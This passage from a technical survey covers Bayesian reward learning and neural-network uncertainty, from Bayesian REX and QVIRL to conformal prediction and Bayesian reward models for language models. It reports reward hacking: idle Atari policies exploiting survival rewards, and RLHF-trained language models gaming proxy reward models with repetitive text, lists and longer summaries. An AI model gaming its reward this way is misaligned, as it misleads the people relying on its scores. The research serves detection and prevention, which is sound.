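To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues run it 100 times and average its feature totals. They multiply this average by each sampled w to get one predicted return per sample, and then take the mean of these returns and their 5th percentile, the value that only 5% of the returns fall below.

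Suppose the posterior in the Breakout example is split evenly between two reward functions, one giving a point per brick broken and the other a point per minute played. A skilled policy that breaks 10 bricks in 10 minutes gets 10 points under both. A policy that never releases the ball breaks no bricks and lasts 50 minutes, so it gets 0 points under the first and 50 under the second. The idle policy has a higher mean (25 versus 10) but a lower 5th percentile (0 versus 10).

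For the real games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked by the true score, and hid the score from the learner. They trained new agents on the inferred rewards and compared them with T-REX, an earlier method that finds a maximum-likelihood reward from the same recordings.

| Game | Best recording | Agent trained on posterior mean reward | Agent trained on most probable reward | Agent trained by T-REX |
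|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Agents trained on the posterior mean reward outscored those trained on the maximum-likelihood reward in three of the five games. Bayesian inference may not explain the difference, because Bayesian REX also trained its features on more tasks. The choice of tasks had a large effect on scores. When Brown and colleagues left out the ranking task, the agents scored below 200 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro. The agents trained on the posterior mean also maximized a single reward, so the spread of the posterior didn't affect their scores.

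The spread helps detect reward hacking. Better recordings also tended to be longer, so a reward for staying alive could explain the rankings. Brown and colleagues therefore evaluated a policy that does nothing, which in Beam Rider and Seaquest survives until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. For comparison, the table includes the best of four agents they had partly trained on the true score.

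| Game and policy | True score | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | Mean after extra rankings | 5th percentile after extra rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – | – |
| Beam Rider, idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | – | – |
| Breakout, partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
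| Breakout, idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest, idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy ranks highest by the mean but lower by the 5th percentile. In Breakout, the 5th percentile also puts the idle policy below the partly trained agent, but it ranks the best player last. No recording had a score above 32, so the posterior contained little evidence about what happens when a player reaches the upper rows of bricks. A low percentile therefore penalizes good play that is unlike the recordings, as well as cheating.

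In Seaquest, the check failed completely. Nearly all the sampled reward functions rewarded survival, so even the pessimistic score of the idle policy was 33 times that of a competent player. Adding one recording of idle play, ranked last, corrected this. In Breakout, adding one recording each of the idle policy and the best player had a similar effect. But someone has to notice or suspect the exploit before they can rank it.

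Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX on a Beam Rider policy learned by an earlier version of their method. The policy dodged left and right between the enemies' lines of fire and hit almost nothing. Over the first 2,000 steps, Bayesian REX correctly rated it below two genuine players. But it rated the agent trained on its inferred reward almost twice as high as another agent whose true score was more than three times as large.

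An ensemble of five separately trained T-REX networks gave the idle policy the lowest mean in all five games, without any extra rankings. But in Seaquest it rated the weakest of the partly trained agents above the others, and an agent trained on its reward scored 0.

### A posterior over values instead of rewards

Bayesian REX depends on rankings. QVIRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, learns from unranked demonstrations and avoids planning in a different way. It is hard to get from a reward to Q, but the reverse takes one step:

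R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. QVIRL therefore keeps a posterior over Q and derives the rewards from it. A neural network gives a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a kernel supplies the correlations between them. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. This is variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for one close to the posterior instead of drawing samples.

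Bajgar and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which the agent knows the reward of every tile but one. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The agent sees one demonstration, which doesn't determine whether it should cross the unknown tile or go around it. Under the posterior mean, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2, so the agent crosses. If it plans with the lower confidence bound from the first section, here the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around. The choice changes when the multiplier on the standard deviation is slightly above 1.

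A larger test used 100 random grids of 64 tiles, with five demonstrations of five steps each. ValueWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, served as the reference. AVRIL is an earlier variational method. In the table, 0 is the return of random behavior and 100 is the best possible return. The worst-case columns average the return over the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior. Each cautious policy maximizes CVaR under its own method's posterior.

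| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | True return, mean policy | True return, cautious policy | Worst cases, mean policy | Worst cases, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

QVIRL is well calibrated here, but the conditions were favorable because the rewards came from the distribution it used as its prior and it was given the demonstrator's exact noise level. Caution raised its return in the worst cases by only 0.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average return over the whole posterior from 106 to 90. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than its mean, so a method that passes a calibration test can still be a poor guide to the worst cases.

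Sampling is more accurate on small grids but doesn't scale to large problems. QVIRL learned Pong and Space Invaders from the screen image and 20 demonstrations, scoring 19.7 and 701. IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces a point estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL was much better than IQ-Learn at predicting an expert's actions in recordings it had not seen. In a simulated lunar lander, using QVIRL's posterior to choose where to ask for the next demonstration worked substantially better than choosing at random.

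### A robot that had never seen mud

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, studied a simulated off-road robot. A person drove it almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The robot then had to cross terrain that included mud.

Each of the three terrains could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, so there are 64 candidate rewards, few enough to calculate the posterior directly. For each terrain, the method calculates the normalized entropy of the weight, which is 0 when the weight is certain and 1 when all values are equally likely. The robot uses the lowest weight, −2, if the entropy is at least 1 − ε, and the posterior mean otherwise.

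| Method | Weight for grass | Weight for mud | Time in mud, route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, uniform prior | −0.26 | −0.69 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Posterior, informed prior | −0.69 | −1.25 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Point estimate | −0.30 | 0 | 31% | 17% | 90% |

No demonstration changed the point estimate for mud from its starting value of zero, so the robot preferred mud to grass. Avoiding mud lengthened the second route from 267 to 436 with the uniform prior, but made little difference to the length of the other two.

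No run used the fallback to the lowest weight, because the highest entropy was 0.981, just below the threshold of 0.99 that Ellis and colleagues set with ε = 0.01. The improvement came from the posterior means. Under the uniform prior, the average weight of any terrain is −0.5 before the robot sees any data, so part of the advantage over the point estimate comes from this lower starting value. With ε = 0.05, the uniform-prior robot would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2 and could no longer have told the familiar terrain from the unknown one.

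### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods need a model of how people's behavior depends on what they want. Suppose the farther of two cafés is better for a person by 2, even after the walk, but they always go to the nearer one because they don't think far enough ahead. A robot initially considers it equally likely that the farther café is better by 2 or worse by 2. If it models the person as noisily rational with β = 1, each visit to the nearer café has a probability of 12% if the farther café is better and 88% if it is worse. After five visits, the robot gives a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 to the farther café being better. If it modeled the person as short-sighted, that probability would stay at 50%, because such a person would choose the nearer café in both cases.

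In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this effect with simulated people who had various biases. They calculated exact posteriors on small problems, so the errors came from the model of the person and not from approximation. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could give the true reward a lower score than the prior did, in which case the robot would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

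They also found that the model doesn't have to be perfect, since in many cases a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A bias can even make the reward easier to infer if the robot models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about half of the missing information.

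*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that real behavior is much more complex than any of the standard models of it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that no model will ever be completely free of error, so it is crucial to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

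Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove results in both directions. When actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead it to a reward that is badly wrong. But their proof constructs a person whose behavior differs from the model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they prove instead that

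expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's real behavior diverges from the model in the states they visit, and c depends on how sharply the fit worsens away from the best reward. Halving D halves the bound. The condition roughly requires that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again later, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

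Hong and colleagues also collected lunar lander games from 10 people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model moved closer to a policy that imitated these players. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues studied point estimates, not posteriors. It is also compatible with the results of Chan and colleagues, because someone who plans only a few steps ahead can be very far from the noisily rational model, and the bound then allows a large error.

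Rankings can keep Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from mistaking poor demonstrations for good ones. Brown and colleagues tested this on small grids, using demonstrations of random behavior. The standard method treated these as nearly optimal, and its average loss was 3.5 with two demonstrations and still 3.2 with 30. Bayesian REX received the same demonstrations with correct rankings, and its loss fell from 1.8 to 0.006 over the same range. With 20 optimal demonstrations and no human rankings, the standard method did better, with a loss of 0.009 against 0.034 for Bayesian REX. The rankings in these tests and in the Atari games came from the true reward, so they contained no human errors.

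Another simple precaution is to assume people are somewhat less rational than they seem. Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong values of β and found that a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. With very few demonstrations, a deliberate underestimate worked best. A low β makes each action weaker evidence, so the posterior narrows more slowly. The researchers suggest that future work infer β along with the reward.

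The robot can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

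In simulations, some errors of this kind made the robot overconfident and others made it underconfident, and the median loss was zero. The worst results came when the person didn't have the best option, and the person's options and those in the robot's model each included some missing from the other. The robot could then take the person's choice as the worst one possible and infer the opposite of what they wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest designing systems to err toward less harmful mistakes and to switch to a safe default policy whenever a person does something the robot considered impossible. The peanut shopper would not trigger that switch, because the pack they bought was on the robot's list.

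## How far neural-network uncertainty can be trusted

Bayesian REX saved time by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. A posterior over every weight would also cover uncertainty about the features, but nobody can compute one exactly for a large network, because the constant P(D) in Bayes' rule is a sum over all possible settings of the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 settings, a number with about 300,000 digits.

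Sampling avoids computing P(D), but the sampler has to explore a posterior with an enormous number of peaks. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output, so a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements. Networks at other peaks make different predictions. A simple sampler also hardly moves, because a random change to a million weights nearly always worsens the fit unless the change is tiny.

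### Five shortcuts

The Laplace approximation treats the weights of an ordinary trained network as a peak of the posterior. It fits a normal distribution centered there that matches the posterior's curvature, or how sharply it falls away from the peak. This takes little enough computation that researchers have applied it to the reward models of language models, but it misses every other peak. The full curvature matrix for a million weights also has a trillion entries, so engineers often keep only the diagonal or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

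Variational inference, which QVIRL used, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution. The common mean-field version ignores correlations between weights and gives each weight its own normal distribution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that this doubles the number of parameters to learn.

Mean-field inference, known for understating uncertainty, can also overstate it, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁ × sensor 1 + w₂ × sensor 2, and the two sensors always give the same reading in training. Both weights have a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and the training data are ten measurements at readings of 1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The data then determine the sum of the weights fairly well but provide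 no information about their difference.

| New input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree (1 and 1) | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Sensors disagree (1 and −1) | 2.0 | 0.18 |

The mean-field variance is nearly twice the correct value on familiar inputs, but one eleventh of it when the sensors disagree. The robot in inverse reward design needed its uncertainty in the second situation. Odgers and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with independent, equally wide priors on the weights, the average mean-field variance on inputs like the training data is never below the exact variance.

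Dropout switches off a random set of units at each training step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions and treating the spread of repeated predictions as a measure of its uncertainty. The method needs no extra training, but the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks usually end up at different peaks of the posterior, but each contributes only one point, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty around each peak. The networks also share their data and architecture, so they can all make the same mistake.

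Stochastic-gradient sampling adds noise to ordinary training steps, so that the weights keep moving around the posterior. Because each step uses only a small batch of data and usually skips the accept-or-reject test that corrects other Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, the samples can be heavily biased.

### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured how much these shortcuts lose by comparing them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface where more probable weights lie lower:

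1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Follow its path in many tiny moves, computing the slope from all the training data each time.
3. Accept the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated path, and otherwise keep the old weights.

Since the ball follows the surface, it can travel a long way and still arrive at probable weights.

The main test used a 20-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each sample took 70,248 moves, and each move required a pass through 40,960 images. Three chains produced 720 samples in total, using as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The computation ran on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Izmailov and colleagues intended the method as a reference for judging other methods, not for engineers to use.

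They also tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five strengths. Agreement in the table is the share of images for which a method's top answer matched that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The Hamiltonian row shows the agreement between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar images | Agreement, familiar | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted |
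|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling, basic | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling, with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

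The Hamiltonian samples beat even the ensemble of 50 on familiar images, but on corrupted images they did no better than a single network and six points worse than the ensemble. The more elaborate stochastic-gradient sampler was closer to the reference than the basic one, but less robust.

The reference may not be fully accurate. In a standard convergence test, 91% of the predicted probabilities varied about as much within a chain as between chains, but some individual weights failed the test badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later found that the chains differed by up to 8% in accuracy on certain types of corrupted data, which suggests they explored different parts of the posterior.

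### Dead pixels

Incomplete convergence probably doesn't explain the poor results on corrupted images. Hamiltonian sampling classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated photographs correctly, while a single network classified 69% correctly. That gap is much larger than the one between chains. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) identifies a cause that would affect even a perfect sampler.

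In MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value 0. The network multiplies the weights on these pixels by zero, so the weights don't affect the likelihood, and their posterior is the same as their prior. The lava weight in inverse reward design kept its prior for the same reason. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes the corner weights toward zero. If noise later brightens the corners, they have little effect on the ordinary network's output, but every posterior sample multiplies them by weights drawn at random from the prior.

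Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel the disturbance, because the network isn't linear. Suppose a unit outputs its input when that input is positive, and 0 otherwise. The familiar pixels contribute −1, so the unit should output 0. If a corner pixel has value 3 and its weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it adds noise with standard deviation 3, which raises the unit's average output to 0.76.

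The same thing happens with any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant across the training data. Noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the sampled networks handled rotation and shifts much better than noise. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the sampled ones were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

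Izmailov and colleagues explain that ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network. But this robustness has a safety drawback. If every member gives an unfamiliar feature a weight near zero, their predictions agree even when the feature is present, and the ensemble gives no warning. Ignoring a bright corner pixel is harmless, but ignoring an unfamiliar feature can also be unsafe, as with the off-road robot that preferred mud to grass and had given such a feature a weight of zero.

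The Hamiltonian samples were slightly better than the ensemble at recognizing unfamiliar images. They gave a random house-number image lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A specialized detector reached 99%.

As a partial remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that tightly constrains first-layer weights in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, sampled networks were about as robust as ensembles in most tests, but still did worse than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast. Using this prior also means assuming that whatever didn't vary in training doesn't matter, which could be wrong for a robot.

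### Cold posteriors

A dispute about whether these posteriors were any good in the first place began with *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). It reported that they predicted worse than single trained networks, and that "cold" posteriors predicted much better. Cooling raises the posterior to a power:

P_T(h | D) ∝ [P(D | h) × P(h)]^(1/T)

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of T = 1. At T = 0.1, each observation is counted ten times, so the posterior becomes much narrower than the evidence justifies.

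*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) explained the cold posterior effect by arguing that common priors imply far more labeling errors than carefully labeled benchmarks contain. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. In their test on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) showed that a wrong model produces the effect only if its posterior underfits.

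The approximation can also be the reason cooling helps. In the two-sensor example, the model and the prior are both correct, yet cooling the mean-field posterior to T = 0.52 gives exactly the right variance when the sensors agree. When they disagree, cooling makes the variance 21 times too small instead of 11 times.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximations on three image datasets, without data augmentation. Cooling the posterior helped mean-field inference considerably and had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation. It made little difference to ensembles trained to push their members' weights apart, and somewhat more to those trained to push their members' predictions apart. Switching between four simple types of prior hardly mattered. Augmentation therefore can't be the only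 cause of the cold posterior effect, and the need for cooling is better evidence of a poor approximation or a poor model than of a fault in Bayes' rule.

Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on validation data, which is reasonable for a classifier that will only see similar data. But a safety system most needs good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs, and there Odgers and colleagues found that a warmer posterior was closer to the exact one. Tuning for reward carries a similar risk. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that Bayesian agents playing simple video games scored higher at lower temperatures, which understate uncertainty.

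### Do ensembles need Bayesian members?

An ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior and a Laplace approximation covers the area around one, so combining them covers the area around several. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested such combinations on images, text and molecules. It ranked five methods by the probability each gave to the correct answers, with 1 as the best rank. SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that training passes through, averaged 1.4 when applied to one network, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary network. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble ranked better than the SWAG ensemble, averaging 2.2 compared with 3.1. The Bayesian ensembles did slightly better than the plain one on unfamiliar data, but often predicted worse on familiar data.

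*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that a plain ensemble is a form of Bayesian inference. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that best explains the data. If the prior may take any form, it puts all its probability on weights that fit the data as well as possible. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior is the same as the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is one such distribution. The proof doesn't make the ensemble's uncertainty any more reliable, though, because this prior gives zero probability to every explanation that training didn't find.

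Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should return to sampling. They report that if each chain starts from a trained network, sampling now takes about as long as the training did. In one comparison they cite, on CIFAR-10 with a network of 11 million weights, sampling reached 91% accuracy and an ensemble reached 90%. They concede that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, and that nobody can guarantee convergence. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that on small artificial datasets, the intervals from Hamiltonian sampling for wide networks almost never contained the truth outside the training range, possibly because the chains had explored too little of the posterior.

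### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Gaussian processes with common kernels become less certain far from their data, but neural networks don't reliably do so. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble to predict California house prices on data that excluded homes with the most extreme values of two features, then tested it on those homes. The variance between the ensemble's members rose from 0.001 to 0.386. This was a clear warning, but the total variance overstated the error, implying a standard deviation of 0.65 when the typical error was only 0.18. In the same test on diabetes data, the variance barely changed, but neither did the accuracy.

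Some methods make uncertainty depend explicitly on distance from the training data, for example by putting a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) argue in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that distance alone can mislead. A classifier trained only on cases near the boundary between two classes will do well on distant, easy cases. One trained only on the extremes may fail near the boundary, even though those inputs lie between its training examples.

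Slavutsky and Blei's method lets the prior depend on the new input as well as on the training inputs. If a feature was constant in training but changes in the new input, the prior changes to reflect that the feature's weight now matters. A second network learns to produce a suitable posterior for each new input by training on small random subsets of the training data, which simulate distribution shifts. Slavutsky and Blei report much better uncertainty estimates on artificial and real data. However, a feature that is constant throughout the training set is also constant in every subset, so the network can't be trained on the kind of change that caused trouble with the dead pixels.

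### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, takes a different approach and doesn't need a posterior. Suppose a model predicts a delivery robot's travel times:

1. Set aside 99 trips that the model didn't train on.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each trip.
3. Find the 90th smallest error, say 4 minutes.
4. For a new trip, report the prediction plus or minus 4 minutes.

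If the new trip comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. For n trips and a coverage of 1 − α, the rule uses the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This guarantee is distribution-free, so it holds for any distribution of trips and any model, though a bad model gives wide intervals.

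But the 90% is an average over trips. Suppose the intervals contain the true travel time for 98% of trips on dry roads and 18% of trips in snow. If a tenth of trips are in snow, overall coverage is exactly 90%. If snow becomes as common as dry weather, coverage falls to 58%. If an agent always chooses snowy routes because the model underestimates how long they take, coverage is only 18%.

Engineers can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to the kinds of past trips that have become more common. This requires knowing how much more common those trips are, and it can't correct for a shift to snow if no past trips were in snow. If the agent chooses its own routes, the mix of trips also depends on the model's errors and changes whenever the model does.

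The robot can combine Bayesian and conformal methods by dividing each past error by the model's standard deviation for that prediction before ranking the errors. The intervals then become wider where the model is less certain, and the average guarantee still holds. But the robot can't calculate an expected reward or the value of checking the bridge from an interval alone, so it still needs a posterior or something similar for those decisions.

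### When an optimizer chooses the inputs

Prediction intervals that are well calibrated on average can still fail for the option an agent picks as best. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and a model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Intervals of ±1.96 contain the true value for about 95% of the plans. But if an agent picks the plan with the highest prediction, that prediction is about 3.2 on average, and its interval almost never contains the true value. A lower confidence bound doesn't fix this, because subtracting 1.96 from every prediction leaves the same plan on top, with an average score of about 1.3 instead of its true value of 0.

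An exact posterior from a correct model and prior wouldn't have this problem. If the plans differed so little in value, the prior would reflect this and pull a prediction of 3.2 back toward 0. The posterior mean would then be right on average even for the chosen plan, as long as the agent chose using only the data that the posterior is conditioned on. Neither the five shortcuts nor a passed calibration test on randomly chosen inputs guarantees this.

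The errors may also be correlated with predicted reward. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 plans a 99% chance of being safe, and 990 of them are safe. The model is perfectly calibrated on these plans. But if it also overestimates the reward of the ten dangerous plans enough to rank one of them first, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in a learned simulator, the agent will choose a dangerous plan every time. A random sample of 50 plans would miss all ten about 60% of the time. It is more informative to test the plans the agent selects, in a setting where failure does no harm, and to repeat the test after each retraining, because the new model will have different errors.

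## Uncertain reward models for language models

A user asks a language model for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer opens with vague remarks about donations and ends by repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". A reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a response, scores this answer 7.1. A larger "gold" reward model, built to reflect human preferences better, scores it −0.9.

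*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show what happens when a language model optimizes a learned reward for too long. The model had learned to write this way through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. The language model, or policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with this score serving as a proxy reward. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

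### The best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't need retraining, and researchers can increase the optimization pressure by raising n.

They measure this pressure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected response, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely the selection made that response, and then averages over all selected responses. Let u be a response's rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n responses could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so

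KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 0.19 for n = 2, 3.2 for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, and in general it is an upper limit on the true divergence. For example, a language model that always gave the same answer would still give it after selection, so its true divergence would be zero.

### A posterior over the adapter weights

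Yang and colleagues wanted a reward model that becomes less certain as responses move away from its training data. They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much smaller matrices. After ordinary training, they applied a Laplace approximation to these adapter weights. Each response then has a normal distribution over its reward, with the ordinary score r as its mean and a variance of

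Λ = gᵀ Σ g

Here Σ is the posterior covariance of the adapter weights, and g measures how strongly the response's score depends on each of those weights. The variance is large if the score depends on weights that the training comparisons did little to determine.

The mean is the ordinary score, so maximizing expected reward would change nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore tried two penalties for uncertainty:

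r − k√Λ (standard deviation) and r − kΛ (variance)

The paper accidentally labels the standard-deviation penalty "var" and the variance penalty "std". Suppose the best ordinary response scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and k = 1. Under the standard-deviation penalty, the repetitive answer, which scores 7.1, would lose to that response only if its own standard deviation exceeded 5.6. Under the variance penalty, it would lose at any standard deviation above 2.3. The variance penalty is smaller for standard deviations below 1.

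The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of people so that they would know the right answer in every case. The gold model chose between the two responses in each pair, and a proxy with only 70 million parameters learned from those choices. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters then wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. From these responses, the researchers could calculate the average result for every n up to 12,500.

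The paper presents its results as curves, without numerical values. When the point estimate chose the response, the gold score first rose with n and then fell. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably. They performed about equally well, though the variance penalty did better when k was as high as 30. An ensemble of proxies also clearly beat the single proxy, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved the ensemble further. The paper states in its conclusion that the method also works in RLHF, but shows no results for this.

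The experiment's conditions were more favorable than those in practice. The proxy's training labels came from the same gold model that later scored the responses, so any human inconsistencies or biases in them were ones the gold model shared. An engineer would also have to choose k without seeing a gold score.

### Averaging several reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models using human comparisons. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each network five times. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size all predicted about 71% of held-out human choices correctly. But when two of them picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time if they came from different pretrained networks, and 57% if they came from the same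 one. The training data did not determine how to score summaries unlike those in the comparisons.

As in inverse reward design, a worst-case choice requires a common reference point. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide one because it depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers trained each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model. With a single reward model, the rate was 85.3%.

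| How the ensemble combined its five scores | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. The cautious rules did no better than the plain mean, except with the smallest reward models, where they did slightly better. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, and using their disagreement added little.

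Ensembles also did better in RLHF, but some forms of reward hacking persisted because all five reward models made the same mistake. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble, the language model wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. A model trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

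### Errors that every judge shares

The effect of shared mistakes follows from a short calculation. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is Jσ² from the individual variances plus J(J − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by J² gives the error variance of the mean:

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If five judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.6σ². About 1.7 independent judges (1/0.6) would give the same variance. Adding more correlated judges can never raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

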